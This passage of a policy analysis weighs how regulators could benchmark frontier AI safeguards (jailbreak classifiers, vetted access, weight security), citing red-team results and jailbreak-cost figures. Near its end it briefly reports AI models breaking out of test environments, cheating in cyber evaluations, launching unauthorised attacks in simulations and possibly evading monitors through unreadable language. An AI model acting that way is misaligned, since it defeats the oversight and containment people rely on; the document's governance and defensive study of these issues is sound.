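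Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and a company could argue that breaching the Code before release does not breach the Act. No court has yet decided this.

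On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she says the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies changed their practices. She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved, so the dates in the companies' answers will matter in judging whether they reported on time.

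In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen describes requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possible later one, though some news reports call the current requests an investigation. She says the AI Office is still analysing the answers to its first round of requests. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups urge the EU to go further, with measures ranging from testing models itself to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

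The Commission has asked about external evaluators and monitoring, but it has not published a decision on whether any provider's tests or safeguards reflect the state of the art. Until it does, providers have the glossary's definition but no equivalent of the British penalty notices to show how an authority would apply it.

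## What a benchmark for frontier AI safeguards could look like

No authority has yet decided whether a frontier AI safeguard reflects the state of the art, but the method the clinic used for its email can give a provisional answer. The method is to rate each safeguard on expert recognition and proof in practice, as TeleTrusT does, and then weigh cost against risk. The safeguards rated below are classifiers that filter dangerous biological or cyber content, access limited to vetted users, and protection of model weights. The ratings are this reference's own and have no official standing.

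### Classifiers

A classifier is a smaller AI program that reads what users ask a model and what the model answers, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its first design in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The researchers wrote rules on permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

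Anthropic reported on two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The first was a prototype that put strength first. About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most dangerous questions in a field, and found none. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The practical version refused only an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of attacks, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

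*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the design that needs much less compute. A very light check on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that reads question and answer together.

| | First generation | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
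| Refused requests, as first reported | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Refused requests, measured the same way | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Attempts by human testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 | 1 |

An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

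Refusals fell by just under a third on the like-for-like figures, whereas Anthropic's reported 87% drop comes from comparing 0.38% with 0.05%. The evidence for the saving in computing power is stronger. In the direct comparison, the later version needed 3.5% of the older design's extra computing, which would cut that overhead from 23.7% to 0.8%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single finding. If the later version were no better than the older one, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks against an intermediate version.

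The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily, this took 10 minutes on one system and over seven hours on another released six months later. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

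In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest ChatGPT.

Anthropic's total of 1,736 testing hours is hard to compare with these times because it adds up the time of every tester. The tester who found the one serious weakness needed 30 hours. That is longer than AISI's seven, but the system was different and the success was less complete. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

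### Access limited to vetted users

A filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also hinder some toxicologists. Sharma and colleagues found that their practical classifiers refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other harmless questions. Developers can reduce these refusals by checking who a user is and relaxing the filter for people with a good reason to ask.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends such programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable at science, and closer oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions. Anthropic's safety standard already includes "trusted users". But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, criticises this and the standard's other deployment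 measures for stating high-level outcomes without measurable protocols.

Developers have published far less evidence about vetting than about filters. The useful figures would be how many unsuitable applicants get through, how many accounts are stolen, and how often someone reviews what trusted users do. GovAI notes that current evaluations focus on the model and do not cover access controls. A vetted researcher can misuse a valid account, as the Haga hospital's employees did, so the value of vetting depends on the checks that follow it.

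### Protection of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its classifiers or vetting. A filter that withstands months of testing therefore provides little protection if the weights are easy to copy.

The usual yardstick comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attacker each should withstand:

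- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable states
- SL5: operations that those states treat as a top priority.

The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The Code of Practice's minimum attacker, the €1 million team, closely resembles RAND's third level.

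Outsiders can only guess how close developers come. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says some weights are still on researchers' own machines, though he expects developers to move them into data centres. The commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* puts OpenAI slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has reached SL2. It also criticises Anthropic for excluding some insiders from its standard shortly before the company had to meet that standard. These are one person's estimates, and the companies may have improved since. If the estimates are roughly right, leading developers' security was below the level of the attacker in the Code.

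The top level is further away. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. A defence that meets the EDPB's market test might not stop them, because vendors cannot sell protection against techniques they do not know. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the five levels to the know-how behind the models. It lists 44 ways to steal that know-how, some requiring only a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

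### How the three safeguards rate

The table uses the clinic's scale, in which one point is typical of research, two points of the state of the art, and three points of the generally accepted rules. Weight protection has two columns because the levels differ so much.

| Question | Classifiers | Vetted access | Weights, SL3 | Weights, SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do independent experts recommend it? | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
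| Does a published standard describe it? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Has it stood up to outside review? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Recognition (average)** | **2.3** | **1.3** | **2.0** | **1.7** |
| How long has it been available? | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| How many leading developers use it? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Has it held up in daily use? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Proof in practice (average)** | **2.0** | **1.7** | **1.7** | **1.0** |
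| Result | State of the art | In use, but hardly tested | Known components, unproven as a whole | Science and research |

Classifiers score well on recognition. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues passed peer review for a leading machine learning conference, AISI credits classifiers with part of the progress since 2024, and technical safeguards are a main subject of the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), whose advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries. Classifiers lose a point on outside review because experts still get past them.

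Vetted access scores low mainly because evidence for it is lacking, so one good independent study could raise its score without any change to the measure. Weight protection gets scores of one for a similar reason, as developers rarely publish tests of their own security. The clinic's mail company would get the same low score if it refused to show anyone its audit results.

A score of 2.3 means that a developer of a model with dangerous biological knowledge would need a good reason not to use a classifier. It does not show that a classifier makes the model safe, because TeleTrusT's method rates maturity.

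### What a classifier costs

Suppose a developer spends €100 million a year on computing power to answer one billion user requests. Suppose also that each wrongly refused request costs it €1 in complaints and lost business, and that an hour of expert testing costs €150. Both generations undergo 1,736 hours of testing.

| Yearly cost | First generation | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | €23.7 million | €1 million |
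| Refused requests | €730,000 | €500,000 |
| Testing | €260,000 | €260,000 |
| **Total** | **€24.7 million** | **€1.8 million** |

In early 2025, a developer could plausibly have argued that classifiers were too expensive, because they would have raised its computing bill by almost a quarter. A year later the increase was about 1%, too small to justify rejecting them. Even the earlier argument might have failed under the Code, because cost does not excuse an inadequate safeguard.

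The total cost can also be compared with the harm the safeguard might prevent. If misuse of the model could cause €10 billion in damage, the later version pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that damage by about 1 in 5,700. The first generation would have to lower it by about 1 in 400. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of something that has never happened, so this calculation is more useful for comparing the two designs than for justifying either.

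The example leaves out the research a competitor would have to do, since it cannot buy Anthropic's system and would have to build its own. Anthropic published its general approach but withheld details that might help attackers, and the light check has to read the internal activity of the model it protects.

### Four ways to set the benchmark

A rating shows that a measure is mature, but an authority also has to decide how well the measure must perform. It could take the required level of performance from four sources.

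| Source of the benchmark | Who decides | How fast it ages | How cost enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leading developers do | The developers | When the leaders change their practice | Out of sight, in each company's own decisions |
| What independent testers measure | Government institutes and research groups | Within months | As the cost of an attack |
| What a standards body writes | Committees, usually by consensus | Over several years | Through what the members will accept |
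| An official reference document | A public authority, after consulting industry and others | Up to eight years in industrial emissions law | Openly, in the definition and in the exceptions |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish a policy on severe risks had done so. The policies describe what each company intends to do, often in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, lists "establishing best practices" for such controls as ongoing work, so even the lower of the Code's two levels is unsettled.

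FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) presented a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" that outsiders can check, built entirely from defences that at least some developers already use. A developer that falls short can hardly claim that the missing defence is impossible or that nobody could afford it. The ICO reasoned similarly when it compared Capita's response times with those of 16 competitors. But FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, and a company can meet it and still be insecure.

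**Independent testers.** FAR.AI also measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its tools. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
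| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This measures the cost of the attack but not the cost of the defence. It is useful for assessing risk, because a safeguard that costs $58 to defeat protects against very few people, though it is not enough to judge whether a stronger safeguard would be proportionate.

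A clean result is also only as reliable as the test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI's search never broke, help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI says it tested a representative set of attacks and held some back.

Tests can also become outdated sooner than their makers expect. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

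The result has large limitations because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI intended. It still matters for benchmarks expressed in money, because the Code's €1 million would pay for several thousand such runs. The NCSC has advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

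*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, proposes measuring a system's safety in normal use and again under attack, using the same criteria. The gap between the two results shows the attack's effect. A fixed method like this makes results comparable between companies, which is the first thing GovAI asks for. GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine filters, access controls and monitoring, as RAND's levels combine security measures.

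A consensus standard would probably come closest to the accepted rules of technology. Members of the standards body that sell AI models would have a say in what their own products must withstand, and they know better than anyone what the measures cost. ISO 27001 went nine years between its last two revisions, and AISI's hardest test would have become useless in half that time.

The benchmark could be an official reference document, like those used under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010. The directive requires large factories and power stations to use the "best available techniques". The Commission works with member states, companies and environmental groups to draw up a reference document for each industry, then adopts the main conclusions as a binding decision. Local authorities use those conclusions to set the limits in each permit.

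Unlike the GDPR, the directive defines its benchmark. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" covers techniques that an industry can introduce "under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into consideration the costs and advantages", as long as the operator has reasonable access to them. The reference documents list emerging techniques separately, and the clinic's research design would belong there.

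Whether a technique is affordable is judged for the industry as a whole, so one badly run plant cannot lower the standard. An individual plant can then ask for a weaker limit if its location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit, but an authority has to justify the exception. For AI, the same approach would make public a decision that developers now make privately when they define acceptable risk.

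The process is slow, since the Commission aims to revise each document within eight years and plants get up to four more to adapt. "Reasonable access" would also be a problem. A cement works can buy a filter on the open market, but a classifier that only Anthropic can build is not available to xAI in that way. An authority could avoid both problems by setting the result a safeguard must achieve, based on recent tests, and leaving the design to the developer.

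### Few firms, secret safeguards and fast-changing models

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only a handful of companies, and they hardly have a common practice. In FAR.AI's test, the safeguards of two of the four models were broken for under $300 and the other two held, so an authority looking for the majority's practice would have found none. If it copied the best developer, it would let one company set the rules for its competitors. Testing every company under the same conditions avoids the worst of these problems.

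Confidentiality is a harder problem, because publishing a filter's design or the location of a model's weights helps attackers. But a company has to be able to contest a finding against it, as the Polish courts held in the Morele.net case. If the AI Office fined one developer for falling short of another's secret safeguard, that developer could not examine the evidence. Test results can be published even if a safeguard's design has to stay secret, which is another reason to define the benchmark by the attacks a safeguard withstands.

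A safeguard's rating should also apply only to the model it was tested with, because the model can change while the safeguard stays the same. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. It warns that a more capable model may even be easier to misuse if it can converse in a language or code that its weaker monitor does not understand. Even for the same model, GovAI wants developers to report separately on each way they offer it, since a version for businesses may have different filters from the public one.

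The last difficulty is that the leading developers' safeguards may not be good enough. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the break-ins by Anthropic's models both began in test environments. The test environments that failed would have met a benchmark copied from the leading developers that June. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

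A company that reports its incidents may be more careful than one that reports none, but the incidents still point to a gap in all three safeguards rated above. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing or stealing the model, and they do little about a model that breaks out during its developer's own tests. Isolated test environments and monitoring of the model's actions would need their own ratings. Evidence on monitoring is also unsettled, since AISI showed in November 2026 that one choice in how evaluators set up a test can undermine the claim that a monitor is reliable.

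### One entry in a reference document

For a classifier that filters biological content, an official entry might look like this. The figures are illustrations.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Each model and each way of offering it |
| Required result | No universal jailbreak within 40 hours of work by outside experts |
| Testers | At least three, with a set budget for automated tools and knowledge of the system's general design |
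| Side effects | At most 0.1% of harmless requests refused, with a separate figure for biology |
| Reference cost | About 1% extra computing power, plus testing |
| Publication | The result is public, and the evidence goes to the AI Office |
| Review | Every six months, and after a new model, a published attack or a serious incident |

Forty hours is more than AISI has reported needing for any system, and more than the 30 hours it took to find the one weakness in Anthropic's later version. It is therefore demanding, but some developers might reach it soon. A seven-hour benchmark would only have matched the best result of 2025.

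The number of hours would need careful definition, because experts can do more in an hour with good automated tools, and those tools improve every few months. Without a fixed budget for tools, a 40-hour test would become stricter each year. That may be desirable, but the authority should decide it deliberately. Developers might also train their filters to survive the first week of testing and neglect attacks that take longer, so the testers should occasionally continue past the limit.

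### Should cost count when the harm could be catastrophic?

The best reason to consider cost is that no safeguard removes all the risk. If a large enough harm justified any expense, a developer could never stop adding safeguards. Even the Kalkar ruling did not require absolute certainty that a nuclear reactor would cause no harm. Developers also have limited staff and computing power, and what they use on an inefficient filter cannot be used to protect the weights.

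Excessive caution does harm too. A system like the first prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, would have turned away doctors and vaccine researchers. Lower cost can also make safeguards more common, because a filter that adds 1% to the computing bill is easier to apply to every model than one that adds 24%. Part of the benefit of safeguards is temporary. AISI cites estimates that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months, and basic techniques can remove the downloadable models' safeguards. An expensive filter on a closed model may therefore give society only some months to prepare, though that time is valuable.

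The developer weighing the cost of safeguards would bear only a small part of the harm. A company that caused €10 billion of damage could go bankrupt long before paying for all of it, so it can lose no more than it is worth. The Gordon-Loeb model shows how much a clinic underspends on security when patients bear most of the damage, and the imbalance is far greater for a frontier AI developer.

The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. In the example above, the later classifier was worth its price if it lowered the yearly risk by at least 1 in 5,700. A developer that preferred not to pay could estimate a reduction of 1 in 50,000, and no authority could prove it wrong. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that people who skip the calculation still make the same guess without stating it. That is true, but stating the guess is only an improvement if someone other than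 the developer can challenge it.

A developer can also postpone a model if safeguards are too expensive, whereas a hospital cannot stop treating patients because security is expensive. The Code already takes this view, which is the more convincing one for the minimum level of protection. Above that minimum, cost is more relevant because it can help a developer choose between two effective safeguards or decide which improvement to make first.

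The two positions now lead to much the same result for classifiers, because the measure has become cheap, but they still diverge over SL5. Securing a data centre against a determined state might slow down all the research inside it, and no developer has shown what that would cost. The GDPR's rule that controllers must consult the supervisory authority when a high risk remains could serve as a model. A developer that found SL5 out of reach would then have to submit its costs, remaining risk and alternatives to the AI Office before releasing the model.
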